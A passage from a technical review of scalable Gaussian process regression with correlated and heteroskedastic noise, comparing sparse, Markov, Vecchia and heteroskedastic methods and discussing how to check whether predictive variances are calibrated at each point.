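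Each machine then reduces its data to a local summary. The main parts are a vector αₖ = CᵀPₖy, with one entry per inducing point, and an m-by-m matrix βₖ = CᵀPₖC, where C again holds the covariances between the training inputs and the inducing points. The summary also contains the derivatives needed to adjust the kernel parameters. A central machine adds the summaries:

α = Σ αₖ and Φ = M + Σ βₖ

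where M holds the covariances among the inducing points. The function values at the inducing points then have posterior mean MΦ⁻¹α and covariance MΦ⁻¹M. The central machine computes the gradient of the bound from the same sums, updates the parameters and sends them out for another round.

If a block holds about as many measurements as there are inducing points, each machine needs on the order of B³m³ operations per round for B of at least 1, however large the whole data set is, and the central step adds m³. A single machine would need about nm²B³. Gal, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2014), in *Distributed Variational Inference in Sparse Gaussian Process Regression and Latent Variable Models*, had already fitted DTC's kernel parameters by adding up sums from separate machines. Parallel versions of FITC and PIC also existed. *Parallel Gaussian Process Regression with Low-Rank Covariance Matrix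 Approximations* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2014) guaranteed the same predictions as the single-machine versions of its methods, but Hoang and colleagues note that these parallel versions do not readily extend to fitting the kernel parameters.

On two million flight records, using 32 cores cut the training time for B = 1 from 85 hours to 6.7 hours. Raising B from 0 to 1 multiplied the training time by 2.4 on the flight records and by 1.7 on a smaller data set of traffic speeds.

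### Four approximations from one formula

Hoang and colleagues show that several older sparse methods correspond to particular choices of the noise covariance. DTC follows from constant, independent noise. The others follow from a noise covariance of K − Q + σ²I, where K − Q is the covariance that the inducing points do not capture.

| Noise covariance before the Markov restriction | Blocks | Order B | Method |
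|---|---|---|---|
| σ²I | any | 0 | DTC |
| K − Q + σ²I | one measurement each | 0 | FITC |
| K − Q + σ²I | many measurements each | 0 | PIC |
| K − Q + σ²I | many measurements each | 1 or more | LMA |

Low and colleagues introduced the low-rank-cum-Markov approximation (LMA). Unlike PIC, it also keeps K − Q between blocks up to B places apart and fills in the rest by the Markov construction. When B is large enough to cover every pair of blocks, LMA becomes the exact GP.

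The match holds for the posterior of the function values at the inducing points, with the kernel parameters fixed. Methods with the same posterior can still predict differently. DTC and FITC predict from the inducing points alone, as does PITC, a variant of PIC with the same noise covariance. PIC also uses the measurements in the test input's block.

The fitted parameters can also differ from those of the older methods, because the original FITC and PIC objectives have no trace penalty. Under FITC's noise model, the penalty for one measurement is λ/(2(λ + σ²)). With λ = 0.9 and σ² = 0.1, this is 0.45, compared with 4.5 under DTC's noise model. The penalty under FITC's model never exceeds 0.5, so there is much less to gain from moving the inducing points to cover the data.

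### Traffic speeds and flight delays

The traffic data contain about 41,800 speeds from 775 road segments during one morning, with five inputs. The airline data contain two million US flights from January to April 2008, with eight inputs such as distance, departure time and the age of the aircraft. Hoang and colleagues used k-means to form 100 blocks for the traffic data and 2,000 for the airline data, set B = 1 for LMA, and tested on 5% of each data set. The table gives the RMSEs.

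| Data | DTC | PIC | LMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic speed (km/h) | 10.70 | 3.75 | 3.54 |
| Flight delay (minutes) | 36.84 | 17.88 | 13.20 |

They attribute the differences to the noise. DTC and FITC are the best approximations of their kind only if the errors are independent. Errors in real data are often correlated, so methods that allow for correlation should do better.

However, DTC is a weak baseline on the flight data. In an earlier test with two million flights, Gal and colleagues obtained an RMSE of 38.92 by always predicting the average delay, 37.65 with linear regression, and 35.31 with a distributed DTC using 100 inducing points. They split the data differently, so small differences mean little, but DTC was clearly not much better than a constant.

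*Stochastic Variational Inference for Bayesian Sparse Gaussian Process Regression* (Yu, Hoang and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach by giving the noise a kernel with its own parameters and replacing point estimates of f's length-scales and signal variance with distributions. Averaging over these distributions matters most when there are many inputs. On a data set of 583,250 Twitter records with 77 inputs, the new version of PIC had an RMSE of 131, against 190 for an earlier PIC with point estimates. On the flights the improvement was smaller, from 24.9 to 21.9, and both figures are worse than the 17.88 that Hoang and colleagues had reported for PIC.

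Yu and colleagues also reported average negative log predictive densities. The last column below shows the best score possible with a single constant variance and the same errors, about 1.42 + log RMSE.

| Data | Method | RMSE | Density score | Best score with one variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | DTC | 37.55 | 8.06 | 5.04 |
| Flights | FITC | 37.05 | 7.84 | 5.03 |
| Flights | PIC | 21.87 | 4.53 | 4.50 |
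| Twitter | DTC | 247.38 | 7.69 | 6.93 |
| Twitter | FITC | 212.67 | 7.21 | 6.78 |
| Twitter | PIC | 131.46 | 6.45 | 6.30 |

PIC scores far better, but on the flight data only 0.54 of its 3.53 advantage over DTC comes from smaller errors. Nearly all the rest comes from DTC's variance, which was much too small. DTC's score of 8.06 is what it would get if it predicted a standard deviation of about 12 minutes everywhere when its errors were typically 38 minutes. PIC's score is about what one well-chosen constant variance would give, so there is no sign that its variance was larger where its errors were larger.

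Even the size of DTC's failure is uncertain, because Yu and colleagues define their predictive variance as the variance of f, without the measurement noise. If they used this variance to score noisy measurements, all three methods would look overconfident. DTC would probably look the most overconfident, because it attributes most of the variation to noise.

### Whether the noise is really noise

When the noise covariance contains K − Q, the "noise" is largely the part of f that the inducing points miss. Adding inducing points shrinks this noise, as it does FITC's correction, but does not reduce a speed sensor's errors.

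Taken literally, the noise model also counts the missed part twice, because the GP that PIC is supposed to approximate has covariance K for f and K − Q + σ²I for the noise. At an input where the prior variance is 1, λ is 0.9 and σ² is 0.1, a measurement would have a total variance of 2.0 instead of 1.1, which is unlikely to be right for any real instrument.

Low and colleagues had presented the same approximation without any claim about noise. In their account, K − Q is the residual of f, the Markov property reduces the computation it requires, and the noise is constant and independent. Their traffic experiments support that account. The table gives RMSEs on the same traffic data, using a kernel that incorporated the road network, with 1,024 inducing points for LMA and 5,120 for PIC.

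| Training points | Exact GP | PIC | LMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| 16,000 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 32,000 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 to 6.9 |

The exact GP assumed independent errors and did about as well as LMA or better. With 8,000 data points, LMA could match it using only 128 inducing points by raising B to 21. If B described the errors of the traffic sensors, its best value should not depend on the number of inducing points. B behaves more like a setting that trades computing time for accuracy. LMA's practical advantage was speed. With 32,000 data points, it took 87 seconds on 64 cores, while the exact GP took over four hours.

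The way PIC makes predictions could account for much of its lead over DTC. Suppose a test input lies a tenth of a length-scale from a measurement but far from every inducing point, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. PITC can only predict the prior mean, which gives an expected RMSE of 1.05. PIC also uses the nearby measurement, which lowers the expected RMSE to 0.45. The two methods have the same noise covariance, so the difference comes entirely from the local data. Comparing PIC with PITC on the flight data would separate the two explanations, but neither Hoang and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report that comparison.

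Yu and colleagues credit PIC's lead both to correlated noise and to its predictions depending directly on the training data. In a footnote, they add that setting the noise kernel's parameters by hand hardly changed predictive performance. That would be surprising if the gain depended on describing the noise correctly.

The errors in these data may still be correlated, since flights on the same stormy day probably share delays that the eight inputs can't explain. But a test on randomly chosen flights can't show whether a method has learned a feature of f or an error shared by neighbouring flights, because either one helps predict the held-out delays. The difference matters when someone uses the model for a different period, because the shared errors will be new.

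### The reviewers' objections

ICML accepted the 2016 paper and published its reviews, in which two reviewers doubted that the central idea was new. Titsias had already derived FITC from an input-dependent noise variance in a 2009 technical report, and one of the reviewers considered the step from a diagonal to a block-diagonal matrix small. Hoang and colleagues cite that report for FITC. They add the extension to PIC and LMA and the distributed computation of the gradient, and the same reviewer considered the practical contribution significant.

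A third reviewer objected that Titsias's derivation ties the noise to quantities that the approximation controls, so the fitting procedure can change the target along with the approximation. The objection applies equally to PIC and LMA in this framework, since K − Q depends on the inducing points. The separate noise kernel of Yu and colleagues weakens this dependence, but their noise covariance still depends on where the inducing points are.

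One reviewer considered the lack of any density score a major deficiency, because a predictive distribution is the main reason for using a GP. Yu and colleagues later supplied such scores for PIC, but not for LMA. Reviewers also asked for standard deviations over the repeated runs and for the number of inducing points. The published version includes neither, only a statement that each method ran in its best configuration.

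Any unfair advantage from seeing the test inputs can't explain most of the gap between PIC and DTC, although it may have contributed to the lower figures of 2016. Hoang and colleagues partitioned the training and test data together, so the positions of the test inputs, but not the values measured there, influenced the blocks. Yu and colleagues set the test data aside before forming their blocks, and PIC still had an RMSE of 21.87 against 37.55 for DTC.

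The hardest objection to answer concerns the order of the blocks. A Markov property requires a sequence, and a reviewer found it difficult to see when the assumption would be justified even for two-dimensional inputs. Suppose the points in the three-point example are taken in the order 1, 3, 2. Points 1 and 2 are now at opposite ends of the sequence, and the construction replaces their correlation of 0.5 with 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. With eight input dimensions, a cell in a regular grid shares a face with 16 others, but with B = 1 a block can be directly linked to only two.

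The inducing points reduce the problem because they capture the broad patterns and leave only local variation to the blocks. The optimality proof of Low and colleagues holds for any order, but it compares only matrices with the same band, so it does not show which order is good. They found that accuracy changed little between 32 and 64 blocks, so the exact number of blocks may not matter much in that range. Hoang and colleagues did not compare different orders.

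Another approach, which needs no ordering of the inputs, sets small entries of the covariance matrix itself to zero. Kassi, Stankewitz and Szabó (2026), in *Posterior contraction rates for banded approximations of Gaussian processes*, keep the kernel value for every pair of inputs within a chosen radius and drop the others. In one dimension this gives a banded matrix. The rule uses only distances, so it also works in higher dimensions, where they note that inputs have no natural order. They proved that the approximate posterior can approach the true function as fast as the exact one, provided the discarded part of the matrix, measured by the greatest length it gives any unit vector, stays below half the noise variance. Dropping the 0.25 in the three-point example would require a noise variance above 0.5. The method therefore needs a large radius when measurements are precise, and its theory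 assumes independent noise of constant variance.

### Errors that depend on time

Time gives blocks a natural order, and it also makes correlated noise identifiable, because the same x can occur at different times. Chokhachian, Katzfuss and Ding (2025), in *Fast Gaussian Process Approximations for Autocorrelated Data*, use the model

y = f(x) + a(t) + independent noise

where x holds the conditions at a wind turbine, such as wind speed and direction, y is the power it produces, and a is a GP over time. Nearby measurements in time share the value of a, whatever their x.

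Correlated noise is a problem for methods that rely on near neighbours. Wind changes gradually, so the measurements closest to a given x mostly come from the same hour and share the same error, and a model fitted to them includes that error in its estimate of f. Chokhachian and colleagues therefore divide the data into interleaved blocks that separate strongly correlated errors, whereas blocks in a Markov model are meant to keep them together. For one turbine with a reading every ten minutes, each block takes every 22nd reading, so successive readings in a block are more than three and a half hours apart and their errors are nearly independent. They fit f with neighbours from within these blocks and then fit a to the residuals.

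They compared this method with two versions of the Vecchia approximation, one that ignores time and one that treats it as another input. For six turbines, they tested the models on randomly held-out readings. For four others, they trained the models on one year and predicted the next, so the two pairs of columns cannot be compared.

| Method | RMSE, random readings | Density score | RMSE, following year | Density score |
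|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time ignored | 8.65 | 3.70 | 4.39 | 2.88 |
| Time as an input | 7.76 | 3.57 | 11.86 | 4.06 |
| Separate time process, interleaved blocks | 6.48 | 3.36 | 3.28 | 2.69 |

Treating time as an input helped on random readings but failed badly on a new year. It makes f depend on time, so the whole prediction drifts back towards the prior mean a year away from the data. With a separate process a(t), only a(t) returns to zero, and the model keeps what it has learned about wind and power. The airline results come from flights held out within the same four months, so a method can benefit from shared errors in that test, as the version with time as an input did here.

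## Noise estimated from neighbours, residuals and repeated measurements

Chokhachian and colleagues kept neighbouring turbine readings apart because their errors were correlated. When errors are independent, the nearest measurements are the most informative, and the Vecchia approximation relies almost entirely on them. On its own, the approximation assumes constant noise, but researchers have let the noise vary by using repeated measurements, modelling the log noise with a second GP, or smoothing the residuals.

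### Conditioning on earlier neighbours

Vecchia's approximation replaces the joint density of the n measurements with a product of short conditional densities:

p(y) ≈ p(y₁) × p(y₂ | c₂) × … × p(yₙ | cₙ)

where cᵢ holds at most m of the measurements that come before yᵢ, usually the nearest. Each factor is an ordinary GP prediction from m measurements and takes about m³ operations, so the total is about nm³. For a million measurements and m = 20, that is 8 × 10⁹ operations instead of about 10¹⁸.

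With m = 0, the approximation treats all measurements as independent, and with m = n − 1 it is exact. *Scaled Vecchia approximation for fast computer-model emulation* (2020) notes that adding neighbours never increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact model. The product is always a proper joint Gaussian density, so the usual methods for fitting parameters still work.

The result depends on the order of the measurements, a problem a reviewer also raised about the Markov blocks of Hoang and colleagues. *Permutation and Grouping Methods for Sharpening Gaussian Process Approximations* (2016) addresses this by choosing the order deliberately. In maximin order, each new input is the one furthest from all those already chosen. For nine equally spaced inputs on a line, the order is 1, 9, 5, 3, 7, 2, 4, 6, 8. With m = 2, input 5 conditions on the two ends, which preserves the broad shape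 of f, and input 8 conditions on its two neighbours, 7 and 9. In left-to-right order, input 8 would condition on 6 and 7, and nothing would link the two ends directly.

For certain Matérn kernels, theory guarantees a given accuracy if m grows like (log n)ᵈ, where d is the number of input dimensions. With n = 1,000,000 measurements, (log n)ᵈ is 191 in two dimensions but over a billion in eight. The guarantee is therefore of little use in high dimensions, though the approximation may still work well there.

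When measurements are noisy, predicting from only some of them can also greatly overstate the model variance. Suppose 1,000 measurements lie practically at z, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. The exact model variance is 0.0001, but predicting from only 20 of the measurements gives 0.005, which is 50 times too large, and predicting from 200 gives 0.0005, which is 5 times too large. The predictive variance hardly changes, because most of it is noise. *A general framework for Vecchia approximations of Gaussian processes* (Katzfuss and Guinness, 2017) allows each value of f to be conditioned on other values of f as well as on noisy measurements. Conditioning on f is often more accurate, because it includes information from the neighbours' own neighbours, but it can be much slower. Katzfuss and Guinness recommend mixing the two in a way that keeps the matrices sparse. Their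 framework also includes several inducing-point methods, in which every measurement is conditioned on the same small set of function values.

### Repeated measurements

Repeated measurements at one input give an estimate of the noise variance without any model of f, because f is the same for all of them and cancels from their differences. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020), a review of simulators with random output, describes using the sample variance at each input as this estimate. For Gaussian noise and *a* measurements, the estimate's relative standard deviation is √(2/(*a* − 1)), or 141% for two measurements, 47% for ten and 14% for a hundred. An accurate estimate therefore needs many measurements at each input, unless a model pools the estimates from neighbouring inputs.

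Stochastic kriging, a method from 2010, puts these sample variances on the diagonal of the noise matrix and fits a separate GP to them to predict the noise elsewhere. Its developers recommended at least ten measurements per input, and it can't use an input with only one. Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski (2016), in *Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments*, removed this restriction. Their method, hetGP, relies on an identity for the squared errors at one input. If ȳ is the average of the a measurements there, then

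Σ (yⱼ − f)² = a(ȳ − f)² + Σ (yⱼ − ȳ)²

The first term on the right treats the average as a single measurement with noise variance exp(g)/a. The second, which we can call S, does not contain f. It contributes

−½(a − 1)g − ½S exp(−g)

to the log likelihood, which is evidence about the noise alone. With one measurement, a − 1 and S are both zero and this evidence disappears.

The averages, the counts and the values of S therefore contain all the information in the full data about f and g. Binois and colleagues proved that using them leaves the likelihood and the predictions exactly the same, while the largest matrix has one row per distinct input instead of one per measurement. For 1,000 inputs with ten measurements each, the number of operations falls from about 10¹² to 10⁹. In a timing test by Patil and colleagues with 50 inputs and 50 measurements at each, this shortcut reduced the run time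 from two days to under ten seconds.

hetGP places a GP on the log noise at the distinct inputs and finds the most likely values jointly with the kernel parameters. An input with one measurement can borrow information from repeated inputs nearby. Binois and colleagues acknowledge that such point estimates don't convey the full uncertainty that sampling would.

The spread of repeated measurements reflects only errors that differ between them. With the error correlation of 0.5 from the earlier example, the sample variance is on average half the true noise variance. This problem affects an instrument that drifts slowly, but not a simulator that uses fresh random numbers for each run.

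### Sampling the noise for nine million simulations

Patil and colleagues combined this shortcut with the Vecchia approximation and replaced the point estimates with samples. The combination has to use the averages rather than the raw measurements. In one case from their example with 25 repeats per input, the 25 nearest earlier measurements came from only three distinct inputs. Using the 25 nearest averages instead covers 25 distinct inputs and gives the likelihood a sharper peak near the true length-scale.

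Their software, bhetGP, uses the approximation for both f and g. By default it runs 1,000 rounds of sampling and keeps 50 draws, with m = 25 for fitting and 200 for prediction. In 50 trials on an inventory simulator with eight input variables, bhetGP had smaller errors and better density scores than hetGP when both had 1,000 training inputs. It improved further with about ten times as many training inputs, which were too many for hetGP.

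The largest test used about nine million simulated temperatures for a reservoir in Virginia. The simulator predicted temperatures at ten depths and 30 days ahead from each of 968 starting days, which gives 290,400 distinct inputs. Each input had 31 repeats, one for each of 31 weather forecasts. Patil and colleagues held out a random 20% of the inputs and repeated the test 30 times. They compared bhetGP with a constant-noise Vecchia model and an earlier method that fits the averages and the variances separately. Both models with varying noise had far better density scores than the constant-noise model, and bhetGP had the best.

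Its coverage was also close to nominal, while the earlier method's intervals were always too narrow. To save time, Patil and colleagues don't sample g at new inputs in this test. For their main results they use the 95th percentile of the noise variance, exp(γ + 1.645τ), which is deliberately cautious. In the earlier example with γ = log 0.1 and τ² = 1, it is 0.52, while the expected noise variance is 0.16. When they used exp(γ) instead, bhetGP's coverage usually stayed close to nominal but sometimes fell short for the 95% and 99% intervals. The earlier method depended much more on using the 95th percentile.

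Patil and colleagues compared bhetGP with SVSHGP, the minibatch method of Liu and colleagues, on a one-dimensional function with 30 repeats per input. They found bhetGP faster and more accurate at every size. However, they gave bhetGP ten neighbours for each measurement and SVSHGP only ten inducing points for the whole function, whereas Liu and colleagues had used between 300 and 2,500. The SVSHGP software couldn't handle Patil and colleagues' larger experiments, so those experiments don't show which method is better.

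### A deep GP for the mean and the noise

hetGP and bhetGP use one length-scale per input variable over the whole input space, so they can still fit a function poorly if it is smooth in one region and abrupt in another. *Generalized and Scalable Deep Gaussian Process Emulation* (Ming and Williamson, 2026) addresses this with a deep GP, which feeds the outputs of one layer of GPs into another. The first layer can stretch the input space where f changes quickly and compress it where f is flat. The second layer has one output for the mean and one for the log noise variance.

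Fitting alternates between drawing the hidden values and choosing the kernel parameters that make the drawn values most likely. If the noise variances and the first layer's outputs are known, the posterior of the mean function is Gaussian, so the method can draw from it directly. Ming and Williamson derive versions of this step that use the Vecchia approximation, for data with and without repeated measurements.

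One test used a function that jumps from −1 to 1, with a burst of noise at the jump. It had 100 inputs, with 20 to 100 repeats at each, and was run for 100 trials. The deep GP recovered the mean much better than hetGP and bhetGP did. For the log noise variance, hetGP had smaller errors with 20 or 40 repeats, and the deep GP had smaller errors with more. Fitting the deep GP took 13 to 15 seconds, compared with 11 to 13 for bhetGP and 0.3 for hetGP. On an epidemic simulator with five input variables, one of which switches infection from outside on or off, the deep GP needed 200 distinct inputs to match the density scores that the other two reached with 500.

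On the same simulator, the Vecchia version with m = 25 or 50 scored nearly as well as the full deep GP. The comparison used up to 1,000 distinct inputs with up to 100 repeats each, a much smaller problem than the reservoir data. All of the tests with varying Gaussian noise had repeats, so the version designed for single measurements has not been tested on such noise without repeats.

### Smoothing the residuals

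Many large data sets have no repeats. Potter and colleagues designed HetNV for these. It keeps a Vecchia GP for f but replaces the second GP with an ordinary smoother:

1. Rescale every input variable to run from 0 to 1, and start with a constant noise variance.
2. Fit the GP for f with the current noise variances.
3. At each training input, take the residual r and the model variance v, and compute log(r² + α(v + current noise variance)) + 1.27, where α is a positive constant.
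4. Smooth these values over the inputs, using local regression for one input variable and a thin plate spline for two, and exponentiate the result.
5. Move the log noise variance all or part of the way to the new estimate, trim extreme values and return to step 2.

The estimates usually settle within five rounds. The procedure is close to Kersting and colleagues' iteration, apart from the smoother and the approximation for f.

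The constant 1.27 corrects for taking a logarithm. If f is known and the noise has standard deviation σ, then r = σz, where z is a standard normal variable, and

log r² = log σ² + log z²

The average of z² is 1, but the average of log z² is not 0, because the logarithm turns small values into large negative ones. To find it, start from the moments of z:

average of |z|²ᵗ = 2ᵗ Γ(t + ½) / Γ(½)

Differentiating both sides at t = 0 turns the left side into the average of log z² and the right side into log 2 + ψ(½), where ψ is the derivative of log Γ. Since ψ(½) = −0.577 − 2 log 2, the average is −0.577 − log 2 = −1.27. Adding 1.27 to each log squared residual removes the bias.

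The standard deviation of log z² is 2.22, so a single residual determines the noise variance only to within a factor of about nine. Averaging logarithms takes about 2.5 times as many residuals as averaging squares to reach the same precision, but it is less sensitive to a single huge residual.

Step 3 adds the model variance v to the squared residual r² because the fitted curve bends towards each measurement, which makes the residuals too small. If the model is correct, the average squared residual at a training input is the noise variance minus v, so adding v gives the correct average. In the first worked example, with one measurement and a noise variance of 0.1, the model variance is 0.091 and the average squared residual is 0.009.

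The other term, α times the current noise variance, keeps the logarithm from becoming very negative when a residual is near zero. But the correction of 1.27 is right only for r² alone. With α = 0.5, the value Potter and colleagues give for their spacecraft data, even a residual of zero gives a value 0.58 above the current log noise variance. Each full update would then raise the noise variance by at least 78%, whatever the data. The iteration can converge only if α is below 0.28, and even then the estimate is too high. If f is known and the smoother averages many residuals, the estimate converges to 3.2 times the true noise variance for α = 0.1 and 1.3 times for α = 0.01.

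Potter and colleagues describe the values in step 3 as approximate rather than unbiased. They don't state α for their simulations, where the intervals were more often too narrow than too wide. Their program may therefore differ from the printed formula, but they haven't released it.

### HetNV in simulation

Potter and colleagues used simulations to compare HetNV with hetGP and with a version of the same Vecchia model that assumes constant noise. They generated smooth functions with smoothly varying noise, took one measurement per input, and used m = 20 for both Vecchia models. They ran 100 repetitions with one input variable and 50 with two, or 25 on the largest grid. They left out hetGP where its repetitions would have taken more than ten hours in total. The table gives averages for the middle of three smoothness settings. Coverage is for nominal 95% intervals, and the correlation is between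 the predicted and true standard deviations of a measurement.

| Data | Method | RMSE of f | Coverage | Correlation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points, one input | Constant noise | 0.039 | 0.88 | −0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 points, one input | HetNV | 0.039 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 5 |
| 1,000 points, one input | hetGP | 0.057 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 305 |
| 5,000 points, one input | Constant noise | 0.132 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 2 |
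| 5,000 points, one input | HetNV | 0.112 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 33 |
| 2,500 points, two inputs | Constant noise | 0.105 | 0.98 | −0.01 | 5 |
| 2,500 points, two inputs | HetNV | 0.085 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 31 |
| 2,500 points, two inputs | hetGP | 0.059 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 164 |
| 10,000 points, two inputs | Constant noise | 0.078 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 20 |
| 10,000 points, two inputs | HetNV | 0.060 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 94 |

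HetNV succeeds most clearly at locating the noise. Its predicted standard deviation closely follows the true one, while the constant-noise model's is unrelated to it. With two inputs, HetNV also estimates f better, by 23% to 30% on the largest grid, because it gives noisy measurements less weight. With one input, its estimate of f is little or no better in most settings.

Some of the one-dimensional results are hard to interpret. Both Vecchia models had larger errors with 5,000 points than with 1,000. Potter and colleagues suspect that the poor coverage with 5,000 points comes from keeping m at 20 while n grows, or from a failure of the optimiser. But the errors did not rise in this way for the roughest functions. For the smoothest functions, all three methods had errors near 0.5 with 1,000 points, several times their errors with 100. Since hetGP doesn't use the Vecchia approximation, m can't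 be the cause there.

Without the repeated measurements it was built for, hetGP had the most accurate estimate of f at every smoothness on the two smaller grids, but its coverage ranged from 52% to 87%. Potter and colleagues computed this coverage at the training inputs, so many of the measurements hetGP had been fitted to fell outside its intervals.

### Whether to keep a second process

Potter and colleagues first tried a second Vecchia GP for the log noise. They report, without giving figures, that the data often determined this GP only weakly and that it reacted too strongly to small errors in the fit of f among a few neighbours. Repeats matter because, without them, the term in the likelihood above that depends on the noise alone vanishes, and a local deviation can count as either signal or noise. A smoother with limited flexibility avoids the worst of these errors by ruling out abrupt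 changes in the noise, but this means it also misses real ones.

In exchange for this stability, HetNV treats the estimated noise as known, which Potter and colleagues give as a reason for its low coverage in two dimensions. Where data are plentiful, this is probably not the main reason. If the smoother effectively averages 50 independent residuals around each input, the estimated log noise variance has a standard error of 0.31. Ignoring an error of that size lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to about 94%, whereas HetNV's coverage was often near 90% and as low as 86%. A bias in the noise estimate or in the fit of f seems a more likely cause. Where only five residuals contribute, the standard error is about 1, and ignoring it matters.

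A sampler such as bhetGP should in principle handle weak evidence better, because its draws of g would spread out and widen the intervals. But Patil and colleagues found that with many inputs it can converge slowly from a poor starting point, so they start it from smoothed log residuals, much as HetNV does in its first round. Potter and colleagues did not include bhetGP in their simulations, and all of bhetGP's large tests had repeats, so neither paper shows whether sampling would solve the problem when each input is measured only once.

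Someone who can choose where to measure can combine the two methods. The likelihood of Binois and colleagues accepts any mixture of single and repeated measurements, so repeating a few inputs in each region can constrain the noise estimate. If the noise is roughly constant within a region, fifty pairs of measurements, each pair taken at a single input, determine the noise variance to within about 20%, however much f varies there.

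## What it means for a variance to be calibrated at each point

Patil et al. and Potter et al. judged their intervals by average coverage over all inputs. Like the MSLL, this average can hide intervals that are too wide in one region and too narrow in another.

### Average, group and pointwise coverage

Average coverage is the probability that an interval contains a new measurement at an input drawn from the test distribution. Coverage within a group is the same probability restricted to inputs in that group, such as those in one region of the input space. Pointwise coverage holds the input fixed, so only the noise varies between new measurements.

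*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, with a range meant to be right 95% of the time. If 4% of the patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for 99% of the others, and the average coverage would still be 95%.

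The distinction also applies to whole predictive distributions. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, call predictions calibrated if, for every probability p, a share p of the measurements falls below the predicted p-quantile. This condition applies on average over the inputs. Calibration at each input requires it to hold at every input separately, so the predicted distribution at each input must be the true one. With Gaussian noise, this means both the mean and the variance must be right.

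### Two noise levels

Suppose again that f is known exactly, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 over half of the inputs and 1 over the other half. An interval of constant width must extend 1.645 on either side of f to reach 95% average coverage. That is more than 16 standard deviations in the quiet half, so the interval contains practically every observation there. The misses fall in the noisy half, where coverage is 90%.

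The table compares four predictions. Widths are averages over all inputs, and a lower density score is better.

| Prediction | Coverage, quiet half | Coverage, noisy half | Average coverage | Width of 95% interval | Density score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with the best constant variance | 100% | 84% | 92% | 2.79 | 1.08 |
| Distribution of all measurements pooled | 100% | 90% | 95% | 3.29 | 0.70 |
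| Correct Gaussian at each input | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| Narrowest intervals with 95% average coverage | 99.4% | 90.6% | 95% | 1.95 | none |

The second prediction is the same everywhere, but on average it is perfectly calibrated at every probability level. Kuleshov and colleagues use a forecast of this kind to show that calibration alone does not make a prediction useful. Predictions should also be sharp, meaning narrow.

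But the narrowest intervals with the right average coverage are not the correct ones. The intervals in the last row are 10% narrower than the correct ones because they miss more often where the noise is high. Shortening an interval by one standard deviation saves ten times as much width in the noisy half as in the quiet half.

On average, the correct distribution gets the best density score, but when two models are both imperfect, the worse calibrated one can score better. For example, a model that predicts a standard deviation of 1, and whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, is calibrated and scores 1.42. Another model predicts a standard deviation of 0.05, but its errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Its 95% intervals cover only 67% of the measurements, yet it gets the better (lower) score of −0.08 because its mean is much more accurate.

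### Checks and what they miss

The simplest check uses standardised residuals, z = (y − μ)/√V, where V is the predictive variance. If the predictions are calibrated and Gaussian, z² has a mean of 1 and a median of 0.455, though Potter and colleagues give 1 as the target for both. The Gaussian with the best constant variance has a mean z² of exactly 1, because its variance equals the average squared error. Its median z² is 0.05, so most errors are much smaller than predicted and a few are much larger, but the median doesn't show where the large errors are.

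The probability integral transform (PIT) replaces each measurement with the predicted probability of a value below it, so a measurement at the predicted 97.5% quantile becomes 0.975. If the model is calibrated on average, these PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1. They cluster near 0 and 1 when the predicted intervals are too narrow, and near 0.5 when the intervals are too wide. A common summary of the departure from uniformity is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between any level and the share of PIT values below it.

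Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, show how bad a prediction with uniform PIT values can be. Suppose f is a constant c, observed without noise, and the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. At input x, the model predicts a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean c + Φ⁻¹(x), where Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile function, so the predicted mean runs from far below c near x = 0 to far above it near x = 1. The PIT value at x is 1 − x, so the PIT values are exactly uniform, and the average of z² is exactly 1. Yet the 95% interval always contains f when x is between 0.025 and 0.975, and never contains it outside that range.

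A third check sorts the test points by predicted variance, divides them into bins, and compares the average squared error in each bin with the average predicted variance. This detects a model that exaggerates or understates the differences in variance between points. It can't detect anything in the constant-variance models above, because all their predictions belong in the same bin. It also fails when the same predicted variance is too high in one region and too low in another. According to *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023), recalibrating with isotonic regression, which fits an increasing step function, gives many predictions exactly the same variance, so their order and therefore their bins are arbitrary.

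Computing coverage by region would expose both the two-level example and the sloping mean, if the regions match the pattern of the errors. With many input variables, there are many possible regions and few test points in each. If a perfectly calibrated model is tested on 1,000 points split equally among 20 regions, there is about an even chance that at least one region will show coverage of 88% or less.

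Testing pointwise coverage directly requires repeated measurements at one input, and distinguishing 90% coverage from 95% at two standard errors takes about 144 measurements. Without noise, every repeat would give the same value. Pion and Vazquez note that a single value can't refute a predicted Gaussian, because a Gaussian allows any value. They therefore study calibration averaged over inputs, which an independent test set can refute.

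Simulated data avoid the problem because the true noise is known everywhere. In the two-dimensional simulated tests of HetNV, the constant-noise model had high average coverage even though it failed to locate the noise.

### Why an exact GP can be miscalibrated

If the kernel, its parameters and the noise distribution are all correct, the posterior's intervals have the right coverage, averaged over functions drawn from the prior. *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression* (Papadopoulos, 2023) confirmed this on ten artificial data sets with 500 training and 1,000 test points each. With the true parameters, the GP's 90%, 95% and 99% intervals missed 10.3%, 4.9% and 1.0% of the measurements.

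An incorrect kernel breaks this agreement even when the computation is exact. Suppose f has a prior variance of 1 and a length-scale of 1, but the model uses a length-scale of 2. One noise-free measurement lies at distance 1 from z. The model's variance for f(z) is 0.22, but the average squared error of its prediction is 0.71. Its 95% interval contains f(z) only 73% of the time.

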